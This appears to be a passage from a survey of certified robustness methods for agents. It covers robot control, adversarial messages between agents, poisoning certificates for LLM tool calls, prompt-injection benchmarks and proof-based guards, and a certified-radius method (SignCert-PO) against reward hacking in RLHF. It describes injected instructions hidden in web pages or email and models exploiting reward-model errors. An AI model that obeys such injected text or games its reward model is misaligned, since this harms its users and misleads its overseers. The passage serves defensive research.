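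One agent, trained with PPO to control a simulated four-legged robot, failed in 99.2% of episodes without any disturbance, mostly by exceeding its safety budget. A version trained to respect that budget still failed in 80.9%, so robustness is not yet the main problem for such agents. Passing the test would also guarantee less than a worst-case certificate, because the confidence limit applies only to disturbances generated the way the test generated them. A stronger adversary within the same disturbance limits could cause more failures.

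An attacker may also alter the messages between agents that work together. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, object to using small perturbation sets here because replacing one word in a message can be a large numerical change and still look normal. They let the attacker rewrite messages completely, but assume that it controls fewer than half of the messages an agent receives.

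Their agent learns to act on a random subset of k messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every possible subset of that size and takes the most common one or, for continuous actions, the median. Suppose it receives nine messages and two are false. With k = 2, 21 of the 36 subsets contain no false message. If those 21 all lead to the same action, the attacker cannot change the outcome. With k = 3, only 35 of the 84 subsets contain no false message, so the attacker could control the vote. A larger k gives the agent more information for each decision but makes it easier to mislead. The defense also needs honest messages to overlap in content, and it does not protect the agent's own sensors.

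### Language-model agents

Text has no obvious equivalent of a small ball around an image, since adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every word. Certificates for large language models therefore use other perturbation sets.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the voting method to models that write text and call software tools. It distinguishes stability, where poisoning cannot change the output at all, from validity, where poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on where to send a payment, with 60 votes for account A, 30 for B and 10 for C. Switching 15 votes from A to B would produce a tie, so stability holds for up to 14 changed training examples. An attacker would have to change 26 training examples to make C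 win, because that requires moving 26 votes from A to C.

A language model writes one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and each token affects the next. A certificate for the tenth token alone would assume that poisoning had not changed the first nine, so Ghitu and Wicker also certify whole phrases. They certified tool calls against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. Every answer requires running many models, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem. Their certificates cover only changes to the training data, so the text an agent reads while working can still mislead it.

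The text an agent reads is a major threat. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which about a quarter of attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4, an older model. It concludes that existing defenses reduce the risk but do not solve the problem.

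Certificates for this setting have begun to appear. ToolCert, an earlier method cited in *CAGE* (2026), gives lower bounds on how often an agent picks the right tool when an attacker writes some of the tool descriptions. *CAGE* itself concerns authorization for agents whose tools return uncertain results. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) addresses actions that draw on several sources.

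*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes guarding against unsafe tool calls with proofs that an action meets stated conditions before and after it runs. One of its proposals against prompt injection is non-interference, a property from computer security under which untrusted data cannot influence protected decisions. These proofs limit what the surrounding software lets an agent do, so they can hold even if the language model is easily fooled, much as the Simplex architecture keeps a system safe when a controller is faulty. But someone has to specify which actions are safe, and non-interference is hard to apply to an agent that reads email, because the email often has to influence what the agent does.

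### A certified radius for reward models

Researchers have also applied the idea of a certified radius to training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. In reward hacking, the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, so its score keeps rising while its responses get worse.

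In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) ask how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign of a response's advantage, which is the response's score minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. They focus on the sign because it alone determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. Their perturbation set therefore contains reward models instead of inputs.

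The last layer of the reward model computes the score as w·h + b, where h is a list of features of the response. If h̄ is the group's average, the advantage is A = w·(h − h̄). Changing w by a vector of length τ can change A by at most τ‖h − h̄‖, so the sign cannot flip until τ reaches

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. Their method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses have an advantage of 0.3, but their features lie at distances of 2 and 6 from the average, so their radii are 0.15 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first response gets a weight of 1/3 and the second gets a weight of −1. Training therefore makes the second response less likely, even though the reward model scored it above average.

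The tests used a larger model instead of human judges. Summaries from a one-billion-parameter model trained with SignCert-PO beat human-written references 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the same training without the weights. SignCert-PO took no extra time per step. With one 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 66.0%, less than both training without the weights (66.9%) and a competing method, BSPO (78.3%).

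The proof covers only changes to the last layer. When Ono and colleagues perturbed the whole reward model, responses with a larger radius tended to keep their sign (rank correlation 0.72), which is evidence of robustness but not a guarantee. A large radius also doesn't show that the sign is correct. A reward model that scores long, empty answers far too high could give them large radii.

SignCert-PO also chooses ε without regard to how wrong the reward model might be. It sets ε for each batch so that a fixed share of the responses falls below it. The radius is exact, but the method uses it as a heuristic to decide which responses to trust. When Ono and colleagues made the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model very small, SignCert-PO did not prevent reward hacking either.

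### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often harmful disturbances fall inside the certified sets. To measure this, researchers would need logs from deployed agents, covering glare, loose cameras, worn motors, misheard instructions and attempted attacks. They could then check whether each disturbance that caused a failure lay within the set that a current method can certify. They cannot measure this frequency using perturbations they invent, as the two very different results for π0 with shifted images show.

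Researchers would also have to compare agents that differ only in whether their training aimed at certificates, using the same data and computing time for each. Korkmaz included such agents but tested them only on Atari games. Guo and colleagues tested a real robot but no certified agent. A combined experiment would replay the logged disturbances at their recorded strength and add attacks designed against each agent.

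Even a certificate that covers only a small set of disturbances would be worth having as one layer of protection if certified training prevented failures inside that set without causing more outside it. But if the training caused more failures outside the set than it prevented inside, engineers would do better to train on the logged disturbances and use certificates only for sensors whose errors have a known limit.
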